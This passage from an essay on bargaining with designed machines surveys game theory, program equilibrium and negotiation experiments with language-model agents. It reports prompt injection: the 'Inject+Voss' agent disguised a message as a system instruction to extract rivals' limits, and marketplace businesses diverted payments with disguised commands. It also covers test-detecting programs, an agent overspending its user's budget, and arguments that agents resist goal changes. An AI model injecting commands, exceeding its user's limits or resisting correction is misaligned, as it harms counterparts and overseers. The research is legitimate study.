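| Both owners reward sales (α = 0.7) | 24 and 24 | 288 and 288 |

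The first owner earns more profit by hiring a manager who doesn't maximise profit. But the second owner can do the same, and when both do, both earn less than they would have with managers who maximise profit.

The result reverses when firms sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices. A manager who charges more encourages the rival to charge more too, so owners reward their managers for keeping sales low. Sklivas (1987) also reached both conclusions.

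Designers therefore want aggressive agents when opponents respond to aggression by backing down, and gentle ones when opponents respond with aggression of their own. For example, someone dividing a fixed prize with an opponent who prefers a small share to nothing would want an aggressive agent. If an alien machine's designers expected it to deal mostly with partners who would copy its behaviour, they had reason to make it gentler than themselves.

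All of this assumes that the managers know each other's incentives. Fershtman and Judd defend this assumption by arguing that owners rarely change these contracts, that managers would learn about them through repeated dealings, and that each owner wants the rival to know. Only the last reason clearly applies to first contact, since a designer who has built a tough machine wants us to know it. But a designer whose machine isn't tough may also want us to think it is.

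Visible contracts can also support cooperation. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) show in *Observable Contracts* that if everyone knows the agents' contracts, any Pareto-optimal outcome can become the only equilibrium of the game. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. In the example above, suitable contracts could give each owner 450, half of what a monopolist would earn.

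*Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* finds that the contracts keep their strategic value when owners can change them before they become common knowledge, but that many more outcomes become possible. Owners can use them to reach any market equilibrium at least as profitable as the outcome of ordinary strategic delegation, including the one with the highest joint profit.

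Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that a contract hidden from everyone outside the firm can't work as a commitment if everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of getting an agent to work properly, and that the owner and agent have the same preferences about income and effort. An opponent then has no reason to expect the agent to behave differently from the owner.

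Katz thinks these conditions usually fail. An owner may then need contract terms that motivate the agent or share risk, and those terms can make the agent a tougher or softer opponent as a side effect. Something similar could happen with a machine. Designers who made a robot very patient so it could endure a long voyage would also have made it a hard bargainer, even if they never expected it to negotiate. We might guess at that toughness from knowing about the voyage, without seeing the design.

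### Conditional commitments

So far, each side has committed itself without conditions. It could instead promise to cooperate only if the other side makes a matching promise. But conditional promises can be circular. If Ann promises to do whatever Bob does, and Bob promises to do the opposite of what Ann does, they can't both keep their promises.

In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) avoid this problem by defining in advance which commitments the players can make. They then show that conditional commitments can make any feasible outcome of a two-player game an equilibrium, as long as it gives each player at least as much as that player could secure alone. This holds even though either player remains free to play without committing.

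The theorem allows too many outcomes to help us much in predicting one. If two parties could divide a prize anywhere between 10/90 and 90/10, conditional commitments would support every division in that range, and the parties would still have to agree on one.

### Agents that read each other's code

Computer programs can make especially direct conditional commitments because one program can read another. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

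Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection pays nothing. A lone defector gets 3, and the player it exploits loses 1. Players who choose directly and meet only once should both defect. Suppose instead that both submit this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

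Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If a player submits any other program, the opponent's program defects and that player gets at most 0. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players will never meet again.

This program is too strict for strangers, because two species that had never met would not write identical programs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding even a comment to one of two identical copies would make the other defect, although comments have no effect on what a program does.

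*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that can cooperate despite having different code. Such a program searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. When two copies meet, each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this circularity. If a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then the system can prove the statement itself.

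If there were a proof that both programs cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof does exist, so both programs cooperate, provided they search through long enough proofs. They also can't be exploited, as long as their system of logic proves only true statements.

Simulation is another approach, but two programs that simulate each other might never stop. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that avoids this by cooperating without running a simulation with a small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's simulated action. When two of these programs play each other, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average, and both cooperate. Against a program that always defects, it is exploited only 5 per cent of the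 time.

One conditionally cooperative program can exploit another. Duclaux and colleagues studied a program that defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and a second that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. They proved that when the two meet, the first defects and the second cooperates, so the first gets 3 and the second loses 1. Two designers could therefore both want conditional cooperation and fail to get it because they disagreed about what a program should do when it can't prove what its opponent will do.

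They also examined programs that can only partly identify each other. In their experiments, a program cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removed. When programs required 80 per cent confidence and the signal was based on behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50 per cent confidence needed a transparency of 0.14, while those that required certainty needed to identify the opponent exactly.

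The precise thresholds depend on the eight programs that Duclaux and colleagues chose. They also proved more generally that if both players can switch to programs that look the same to the other side but behave differently, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing a program doesn't solve the problem if it can detect the tests and behave differently afterwards.

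The players in these models also know which programs their opponents might have submitted. This assumption is like Harsanyi's, that both sides know the distribution of types, and it is just as strong when the opponent is an alien.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Two parties that can read each other's code still have to work out which deal to choose. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, ask whether designers can make conflict less harmful without first settling which deal is right. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the agents' instructions that leaves no designer worse off, however the agents would otherwise have bargained.

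In one example, two countries want the same desert and appoint delegates to decide whether to demand it. By default, the delegates always raise an army, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. If both delegates demand the desert, the countries go to war.

The countries can agree to give their delegates two new instructions: never raise an army, and treat an unarmed clash as if it were as bad as war. The table shows what the countries themselves get.

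| Delegates' choices | Default instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3 each | 1 each |
| Only one demands it | 2 for that country, 0 for the other | The same |
| Neither demands it | 1 each | 1 each |

Banning armies would not be enough, because a country that expected its rival to back down, and so to get 2, would reject the ban. With no war to fear, both delegates would demand the desert, and each country would get only 1. Under the new instructions, delegates are as afraid of a clash as before, so they should make the same demands as before. If each would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, the countries' average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. Neither country needs to know these figures to see that the new instructions can't leave it worse off.

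The argument assumes that delegates never choose an option that is worse for them than some alternative, whatever the other delegate does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The instructions must also be public and binding, and each country's instructions must apply only if the other country gives matching ones. Otherwise a country could secretly tell its delegate to send an army.

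This gives designers another reason to build agents with goals unlike their own. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes "surrogate goals", in which a designer makes a machine care about something new slightly more than about the designer's real goal. Anyone who threatens the machine then has reason to threaten the new thing, and carrying out the threat does the designer little harm. An alien machine might therefore seem anxious to protect something its makers never valued.

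Later research has tried to make such agreements easier to reach. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), programs renegotiate if their original demands clash, and move to an outcome that is better for both. But the prospect of renegotiation can encourage bigger demands. A party that would have demanded half might demand 60 per cent because it knows that a clash will no longer be disastrous. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that the known solutions rely on each side being able to check how the other would have behaved in situations that never arise.

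Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, point out that proving a delegate has new goals seems to require seeing deep into how it makes decisions. They instead use promises that others can check afterwards. The parties play a "token game" in which each announces a choice. They have promised beforehand what they will actually do for every combination of announcements.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments between the parties. One of their examples is a version of Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve:

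| Choices | Ordinary game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares and the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

Each payoff x in the ordinary game becomes x/2 + 2.5. This preserves the structure of the players' incentives, so they should announce what they would otherwise have done. The extra value comes from an outcome the players would normally never reach, worth 8 to the first player and nothing to the second. They promise to use it unless both announce "dare". The first player then pays the second 3 if only the first announced "dare", 5 if only the second did, and 4 if neither did. If both announce "dare", a lottery decides whether they really clash or both swerve.

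Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 random games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Payments made safe improvements available much more often than earlier methods did, but they also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on one, since a payment that helps one side comes from the other. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the same reasoning to choices between sets of rules when nobody can predict how people would behave under any of them.

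### Machines built for other opponents

An alien machine's designers chose its traits for the opponents they expected, who were probably not us. Suppose everyone on the machine's home world can read its settings, so its designers made it insist on 80 per cent. At home it gets 80 per cent and never has to refuse an offer. We can't read the setting, so we offer half. The machine refuses, and both sides lose a deal that would have helped them. If its designers had expected opponents who couldn't read its settings, they would have had little reason to make it so tough.

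Design also gives a machine no general reason to be honest. Schelling's buyer tells the truth about his bet because the seller can check the bet and the truth gets him a lower price. Similarly, a machine has no need to lie about a high minimum that others can verify. But if nobody can inspect the machine, its designers may want it to exaggerate, so we should give little weight to what it says about its limits.

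A machine that cooperates only with programs like itself may treat us as badly as an ant treats a stranger from another colony. One that looks for proof of cooperation might cooperate with us if we could give it something to examine. Duclaux and colleagues note that a company's bylaws or a country's constitution can count as a "program", so humans are at least partly readable. It is less clear whether we could verify an alien's code over a radio link, or whether the alien could verify our laws.

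In these models, the outcome depends more on how well others can predict an agent's behavior than on whether the agent was designed. A designer gains nothing by setting a high minimum if it is secret, while an evolved creature with a visible temper can gain without any designer, as in the models where selection acts on preferences. So learning only that an alien was designed should make us less sure of its traits, but it shouldn't make us expect the alien to be tougher or more cooperative. If we also learn that its usual opponents could predict its behavior, we have reason to expect commitments, but these could be to demand a large share or to cooperate with those who cooperate. If we can't predict its behavior ourselves, those commitments may benefit neither of us.

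## Bargaining experiments with machines

Humans built the only designed negotiators that anyone can observe. Most of the ones researchers have tested recently are language models, which companies train first on human writing and then to follow instructions. A researcher can have a model play the ultimatum game thousands of times, then alter its internal workings and repeat the game, which is far harder to do with a living bargainer.

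By late 2026, newer models had overtaken most of the ones in these experiments, so the numbers may not apply to the machines people now use. But the older models are also designed agents, so the experiments can still show what sorts of bargaining traits design produces and how easily a designer can change them.

### Sharing and refusing

In the dictator game, where the recipient has no say in the split, people give away about 28 per cent of the money on average. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small and widely used model, gave away 46.4 per cent. Changing one word of its instructions from "generous" to "selfish" lowered its giving from 49.1 to 22.1 per cent. The model had no use for money, so its giving is very weak evidence of benevolence.

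Zhang and colleagues then compared the model's internal activity under the two instructions and picked out the pattern that distinguished them. In games with neither instruction, adding this pattern moved the model towards an equal split, and subtracting it moved the model towards giving nothing. The pattern also affected how much the model invested in a trust game, in which an investor hands over money in the hope that a partner will return some of it. The model normally invested 16.4 per cent of its money, but 43.2 per cent with the pattern added and 2.8 per cent with it subtracted. Its answers to three trick questions in arithmetic hardly changed, so the pattern doesn't simply push every number up or down.

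In the ultimatum game, adding the pattern raised both the model's offers and the smallest offer it would accept. A benevolent responder should accept less, because it puts some value on what the proposer keeps. The pattern therefore looks more like a preference for equal shares than benevolence. A designer with this kind of access could give a machine a strong sense of fairness, or remove it, without any of the history that fairness required in the evolutionary models.

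Designers can also produce traits they never chose. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) had models play an ultimatum game in English and three Indian languages, with two or three rounds of conversation on average.

| Language of the instructions | Average opening offer | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 43 | 92% |
| Hindi | 46 | 84% |
| Gujarati | 45 | 75% |
| Punjabi | 41 | 69% |

The models made similar opening offers in every language, but their willingness to accept offers varied, and they were harder to satisfy in Punjabi. Their designers presumably did not intend this. The models may have learned from much less Punjabi text, and some of the failures may be misunderstandings rather than tough bargaining. An alien machine would also have to bargain with us in a language new to it, and its designers could not have tested how it behaved in that language.

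### Remembering the game or playing it

Language models learn from text that includes decades of research on the ultimatum game, so a model that refuses a low offer may be repeating what it has learned about people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most models refused unfair offers more often after researchers steered them towards sadness or disgust, as human players do. It adds that the effect may be so consistent because descriptions of the human results are common in the models' training data.

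In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) changed the payoffs to separate memory from calculation. In the altered game, the responder got 40 points out of 100 for refusing, so a responder that cared only about points should refuse any offer below 40. Bin Tareaf gave models fixed offers of 10 to 50 points, twenty times each, in both this game and the ordinary one.

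Only one of the twelve models in the study put its threshold where the payoffs required, and it was the only one with special training in reasoning. Two others moved their thresholds part of the way, and two moved them in the wrong direction. Three never had a threshold. Another had a threshold only in the altered game, but at the level typical of people instead of at 40.

The models also resembled people mainly at the start of a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 points a round and can put some into a pool. Each point in the pool returns 0.4 points to every player, so the group gains from a contribution but the contributor loses. People contribute about half their points at first and less in later rounds. Eight of eleven models came close to the human figure in the first round, but none matched it in the last round.

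In another test, swapping the order of two actions in the instructions lowered one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points. If a bargaining disposition has to be stable, that model hardly had one. Someone who had watched it cooperate a hundred times could still have badly mispredicted what it would do in the next game.

Because language models learn from human text, their resemblance to people is poor evidence about designed agents in general. Suppose that either 80 per cent of designed agents refuse very low offers or only 20 per cent do. If we met a machine that had nothing to do with humans and it refused such an offer, the odds on the first possibility would rise fourfold. Now suppose that a language model has a 90 per cent chance of picking up the habit from human writing, and is otherwise like any other designed agent. The chance that it refuses low offers is

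0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 or 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92,

depending on which possibility is true. Seeing it refuse therefore multiplies the odds by only 0.98/0.92, or about 1.07. Testing a hundred models would add little, because they all learn from much the same text.

A language model that does not refuse low offers is much better evidence about designed agents than one that does. The chance of finding such a model is 0.02 if most designed agents refuse low offers and 0.08 if few do, so finding one shifts the odds fourfold toward few, as much as it would for a machine with no human influence. Differences between models and humans should therefore count for more than similarities, although a difference may come from one company's method of building machines rather than from design in general.

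The resemblance does support a narrower guess, that an alien machine trained on its makers' records would open a negotiation somewhat as they would.

### A competition between sets of instructions

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so the agents differed only in their instructions. Each agent bargained with every other over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. The first analysis covered about 120,000 negotiations, and MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a later one that covered more than 180,000.

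Vaccaro and colleagues used another model to score each agent's instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached deals more often but got less out of each one. In negotiations over leases and jobs, where both sides could gain by trading concessions, warm agents still earned more overall because they failed to reach a deal much less often. Dominant agents got more out of the deals they made, but they and their partners created less value together.

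Bargaining theory predicts the same pattern for benevolence, but these agents only acted warm. One successful agent, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to put rapport above everything else, and also to use whatever it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. A person who stays friendly through a long negotiation may well have some goodwill, since most people find it hard to fake friendliness for that long. But a designer can instruct an agent to be both friendly and greedy, so a friendly message from Cowen's robots would be very weak evidence that they were benevolent.

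Open ruthlessness did badly. An agent called "The Art of the Deal" was instructed to use ruthless tactics and disregard fairness, and other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to claim much value. All of those agents ran on a model trained on human text, so they may have walked away because people would. We can't assume that an alien machine would do the same.

The agent that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", sent its opponents a message disguised as a system instruction. The message asked them to list their offers from first to last and promised to keep the answer hidden. If an opponent complied, its answer revealed how far it would go, and Inject+Voss could hold out for that. Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 4 per cent on its opponents' ratings of the experience.

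If a machine cannot accept less than a fixed minimum, it benefits when others can read its settings. The machines that Inject+Voss exploited were flexible, so being readable hurt them by revealing how much more they would concede.

The overall winner, "NegoMate", relied on preparation, with instructions to work through its aims, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before negotiating. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations, claimed more value than 93 per cent of the agents and left its opponents more satisfied than 97 per cent of the agents did.

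The competitors wrote their own instructions, so the warm agents may have had better instructions in other respects too. The competition is therefore stronger evidence that instructions matter than that warmth does. The same model acted like a therapist, bullied its opponent or stole secrets, depending on about a page of text, so an opponent who knew only which model it faced could not have predicted which behavior to expect.

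### Trading belongings and finding a seller

Instructions mattered less in a trial with real goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how, for a week in December 2025, 69 of the AI company's employees let its Claude models buy and sell their belongings. Each agent had $100 to spend and made deals without anyone checking them first. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and honoured the trades from one of them, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

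In two of the versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, with an average price of about $20. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38 and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice, and rated their deals as no less fair.

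Some employees had told their agents to bargain hard. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices. Once Anthropic adjusted for that, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the competition. With only a few hundred deals, Anthropic could easily have missed an effect that showed up over 120,000 negotiations, and a request to haggle is much less detailed than a full strategy. But in this market, the model clearly mattered more than its user's instructions. Both models came from the same company, so knowing who had designed an agent would not have revealed how well it would bargain.

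The advantage of a stronger model varies with the setting. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 per cent more in simulated retail negotiations, compared with roughly 12 per cent in Anthropic's market. It also describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when its user had hoped to spend $500. If an alien machine can exceed its instructions as easily, its makers may not honour a deal it accepts on their behalf.

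Finding the right partner is a different problem from haggling with one. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. The customers' agents searched for a restaurant or contractor, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for an order. As customers' agents, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when they received a list of the three best matches. They and the other models did worse with longer lists from an ordinary search.

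Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market. Replying quickly was therefore 10 to 30 times as advantageous as making a better offer. Chimpanzees and bonobos that had an alternative used it more than these agents did. An agent that never waits for a second offer bargains as if it were extremely impatient, even if it would lose nothing by waiting. The agents' instructions in this market were to find the lowest price, so this was another trait that nobody had asked for.

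The models differed most in how easily a business could deceive them. Some businesses' descriptions contained invented awards, fake reviews or commands disguised as instructions from the system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these, but the disguised commands often diverted every payment by GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. So an alien who had studied one of these models would have learned little about how far to trust another.

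Machines can also miss a good deal because they fail to consider it from the other side's position. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) describes an experiment in which copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represented three groups. One group chose a plan for all three to vote on, and any group could veto it. As voters, the models behaved as simple theory predicts. They approved all 37 plans that helped everyone and voted against every plan that would have reduced their own group's points.

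The proposers did much worse. Two of the four plans would have helped everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have picked one of them in about 30 of the 60 games. The models did so in six. When Ali showed them how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. The proposers already had the payoffs and the rule that all three votes were needed, but they had not used the payoffs to work out which plans would win those votes. A poor offer from a machine may therefore be a mistake rather than a sign of greed, and it could be worth explaining what we would accept before concluding that no deal is possible.

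In an earlier experiment that Ali describes, GPT-4.1 played a similar game under two voting rules. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 plans passed, all at some group's expense. When each group had a veto, only two plans passed. Both helped every group, so the veto protected the weakest group without making the model more generous.

### How people treat machines

People's expectations of a machine, correct or not, also affect a bargain. Dev, de Kleijn and Mukherjee (2026), in *Dictator game decisions with robot recipients*, asked 451 students in India and the Netherlands how much money they would give to each of 18 commercially available robots, from humanoids to industrial machines.

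When the money was imaginary, students gave the robots about 48 per cent, much as Llama did with its own imaginary money. When the money was real and they could keep what they didn't give, they gave 35 per cent. In a final version, also with real money, students first chose whether to give the robot anything. They agreed only 39 per cent of the time, and average giving fell to 18 per cent. Those who gave therefore gave nearly half. Much of the generosity in the earlier versions probably came from being asked to name an amount.

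Students in the two countries behaved similarly. They gave more to robots they found likeable or human-like, and to robots they would trust with jobs such as cooking or looking after their family. These impressions all depend partly on the designer's choices. If alien designers knew this about us, they could make their negotiator charming for the same reason that Schelling's buyer makes a bet, to change what the other side does.

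Other experiments have varied how much of a mind a machine appears to have. In one, 202 people read a description of a machine and then divided 20 lottery tickets with it. In the dictator game, they gave more if the description said that the machine had feelings, apparently out of kindness. In the ultimatum game, where the machine could refuse, they also offered more if it was described as capable of sophisticated reasoning, seemingly out of caution.

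Apparent intelligence had the opposite effect in a longer negotiation. A machine that seemed less capable of thought earned more points than one that seemed cleverer, although both used the same tactics. Perhaps people relaxed with the simpler machine, or felt less need to beat it. When a machine seemed to have feelings, people sent more emotional messages, but the points were unaffected.

The participants in these experiments were responding to descriptions and displays that the experimenters had made up, so the results are not evidence about what machines are like. They do suggest how a human negotiator might go wrong with Cowen's robots. If a robot told us it had feelings, we might make a more generous offer without being able to check the claim.

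### Attitudes to other civilisations

Few experiments have tested how a machine regards intelligent beings other than its makers. The closest involve the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that advanced civilisations elsewhere, which he calls the cosmic host, may have norms that humans and any superintelligent machines they build ought to respect.

In early 2026, a researcher tested whether language models would put the cosmic host's norms ahead of human interests. The test used 30 moral dilemmas, which language models had helped write from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous stories. The possible answers favoured human welfare, the reduction of suffering or the host. The models answered under one of two sets of principles, one assuming that the host was 10 per cent likely to exist and the other 90 per cent.

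Claude Opus 4.5 strongly favoured human welfare. GPT-5.1 usually chose to reduce suffering. Gemini 3 Pro was the easiest to influence and sided with the host more often when the principles treated the host as likely to exist. Overall, the models' answers centred on humans, and the principles did not easily change that.

The test used only thirty dilemmas, and a model's answer to a story may not match what it would do in a negotiation. But the three models had different priorities even though they had all learned from similar human writing, so that writing alone can't explain the differences. The companies' later training probably explains them, which would mean that a designer's choices can affect how a machine weighs outsiders against its makers.

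We should expect human-centred answers from machines that learned from human writing and that companies trained to serve human users, so these answers can't show that machines in general care about humans. Aliens who built machines the same way might get machines just as attached to their own makers, and humans would be outsiders to them.

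## How the number of design layers changes the inference

Cowen's last question is whether the number of levels of design matters if the robots' designers were themselves designed robots. Each level, or design layer, is a step in which one agent designs its successor. A robot built by an evolved species is one layer from evolution, and a robot built by that robot is two.

The effect of adding design layers depends on what happens to a trait at each layer. If every robot copies its goals exactly into the next, the hundredth robot has the same goals as the first. If each copy shifts the goals slightly in the same direction, the changes add up. If several designs compete, later robots will mostly have the traits of the designs that were copied most, even if no designer intended that.

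### Why a designer would keep its goals

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all advanced systems will protect their goals from modification, just as they will want energy and safety. An agent judges a change by the goals it has now, as in Menezes's tile puzzle. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) points out that a robot that wants only to play chess would resist acquiring a taste for draughts, because it would then play less chess. For the same reason, it would build successors that want to play chess.

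Machines can also copy more accurately than animals. *On the Origin of Samples* (Yampolskiy, 2016) quotes Minsky's observation that many computers keep spare copies of their most important programs and regularly check them for errors, and that no animal has evolved a similar scheme.

If every robot copies its goals exactly, the number of layers makes no difference. In an earlier example with invented numbers, 10 per cent of designing species were benevolent to outsiders, but only about 6 per cent of their machines were. If those machines copied their goals perfectly, the share would still be about 6 per cent at the hundredth layer. A robot that got the wrong goal by mistake would also pass it on unchanged.

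Agents do sometimes have reason to change their goals. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro describes an agent that adds a desire for revenge to its goals and shows this to its opponents so that they believe its threats. Schelling described this kind of commitment, but here the desire for revenge becomes one of the agent's own goals, and its successors may inherit it. A long chain of robots could collect several such goals from quarrels with opponents that no longer exist. *Rational agents have universal drives* adds that a very poor agent might accept payment to change its goals, and that a defeated one might give up some of them to avoid destruction.

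An agent can also pass its goal on to a successor but change how the successor bargains. A robot that cares about chess, for example, can build a patient successor or a stubborn one, depending on which will secure more chess. If each designer copies its goals faithfully, benevolence should therefore stay constant across layers, because it is part of what an agent values, but toughness could still change.

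### Trusting a successor

A robot that wants to preserve its goals needs assurance that its successor will pursue them. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* covers how an agent can trust a series of successors to do this. An agent "tiles" if it would choose to build successors that share its important properties. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed why such trust is difficult for agents that act only on what they can prove.

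Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving that it is safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule using the same system of logic. The agent can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it has to prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe.

Löb's theorem, which helped programs cooperate in the models of bargaining agents, is an obstacle here. It implies that an agent able to prove this general statement could also prove that every action is safe, including disastrous ones.

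The agent could trust a successor that used a weaker system of logic, but that successor would need to build a successor with an even weaker one. If only ten weaker systems were available, the chain would stop after ten layers.

This limits what agents can prove, but it doesn't show that their goals would drift. People raise children and train apprentices without proving anything about them. Abram Demski, who has worked on tiling for years, writes in *Seeking Collaborators* that he has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem because results about probability seem strong enough. He also says that most existing decision theories fail the tiling test, and that one attempt to pass it relied on programs that could look ahead to the output of any computation, including their own.

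A real designer can't foresee exactly what a cleverer successor will choose. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines what happens when an agent's prediction of its own later choices is slightly wrong. The error carries over into the final result without growing, so a change to the agent can look better than no change by at most the size of the error. One error may hardly matter, but each new design layer can add another.

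### How quickly the first designer's influence fades

Suppose that each robot keeps a fraction a of its designer's trait and that the rest comes from the design process. Let b be the bias of that process, the value that robots would have if their designers passed on nothing of themselves. The bias might come from the usual training methods or from tests that every robot must pass. If tₙ is the trait after n layers and t₀ is the first designer's own trait, then

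tₙ = atₙ₋₁ + (1 − a)b, which gives tₙ = b + aⁿ(t₀ − b).

The first designer's influence after n layers is therefore aⁿ.

| Fraction kept at each layer | Influence after 1 layer | After 10 layers | After 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% | Almost none |
| 0.9 | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% | 61% |

In the earlier patience example, the best guess for an evolved alien's discount rate was 4 per cent a year, halfway between the human rate and the prior mean. Suppose that such aliens start a chain of robots, that a is 0.9, and that the design process favours a rate of 1 per cent. Our best guess then falls to about 2 per cent after ten layers and 1 per cent after fifty. The human rate had half the weight in the original guess, but it has only 17 per cent after ten layers. To predict a robot's discount rate after fifty layers, we would need to know about alien engineering,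 and studying humans would hardly help.

Robots descended from a kind species and from a cruel one would also become more alike, as long as both species used similar design processes. That doesn't necessarily make a robot easier to predict, since we may know even less about how aliens design robots than about how aliens evolve.

Designers can limit the decay by going back to the original. Suppose that each robot gets 90 per cent of a trait from its designer, 5 per cent from a record of the first designer and 5 per cent from the bias of the process. The first designer's influence then settles at

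0.05/(1 − 0.9) = ½,

however many layers follow. Whether the robots kept good archives could therefore matter more than how many layers there were.

### Learners who learn from learners

So far, the formula has taken the bias b as given. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) shows where such a bias could come from. The paper studies language, which people learn from others who learned it the same way, but its proof applies to anything one learner infers from another's behaviour. A machine trained on its designer's records learns in a similar way.

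Each learner in the chain gives each hypothesis h a prior probability P(h). It sees data d produced by the previous learner and uses Bayes' rule to calculate P(h|d), the probability of h given the data. It then adopts a hypothesis at random according to these probabilities, so if P(h|d) is 70 per cent, it adopts h 70 per cent of the time. Finally, it produces data for the next learner.

Now suppose that the hypotheses of learners at some point in the chain are distributed exactly as in the prior. The data they produce then appear with probability P(d), the average of P(d|h) over the prior. The chance that the next learner adopts h is

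Σ P(h|d)P(d) = Σ P(d|h)P(h) = P(h),

where the sums run over all possible data. The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all possible data add up to 1. So once the chain matches the prior, it stays there. A standard result about random processes shows that it will also get there from any starting point, provided that learners can eventually move from any hypothesis to any other. The first learner's hypothesis enters the chain only once, whereas the prior has an effect at every step.

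More data at each step slows this process but doesn't change where it ends, unless transmission is perfect, in which case the first learner's hypothesis lasts forever.

An example with two dispositions shows the connection with the decay model. Suppose that a generous robot has an 8 per cent chance of producing a selfish successor, and that a selfish one has a 2 per cent chance of producing a generous successor. Griffiths and Kalish's formulas give a long-run chance of generosity of

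0.02/(0.02 + 0.08) = 20 per cent,

and the fraction that survives each layer is a = 1 − 0.02 − 0.08 = 0.9. After ten layers, a robot has a 48 per cent chance of being generous if the first one was generous and a 13 per cent chance if the first was selfish. After fifty layers, both chances are about 20 per cent.

Generosity is much less likely to last if it can be lost but never regained. If a generous robot has a 1 per cent chance of producing a selfish successor, and selfish robots never produce generous ones, a chain that starts generous has a 37 per cent chance of still being generous after 100 layers. After 500 layers, the chance is less than 1 per cent.

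### Other ways of learning

The result changes if each learner adopts the most probable hypothesis. Griffiths and Kalish work through a case with two partly overlapping languages and speakers who sometimes make errors. Suppose the languages agree in half of all situations, speakers make errors 5 per cent of the time, and learners start out giving the first language a probability of 60 per cent. Learners who choose at random in proportion to the probabilities end up using the first language 60 per cent of the time, while learners who always pick the most probable language end up using it about 95 per cent of the time. The second figure would be the same if the starting probability were 51 per cent or 90 per cent.

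An engineer who builds whichever design looks best is probably more like these maximising learners, so a long chain of designs could turn a barely noticeable bias into a nearly universal trait. If we met many robots that all refused low offers, we couldn't conclude that any of their designers had strongly favoured refusing. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) describes a similar model in which the strength of the bias made no difference to the result. The result depended on how much data each learner saw, and learners who saw less exaggerated the bias more.

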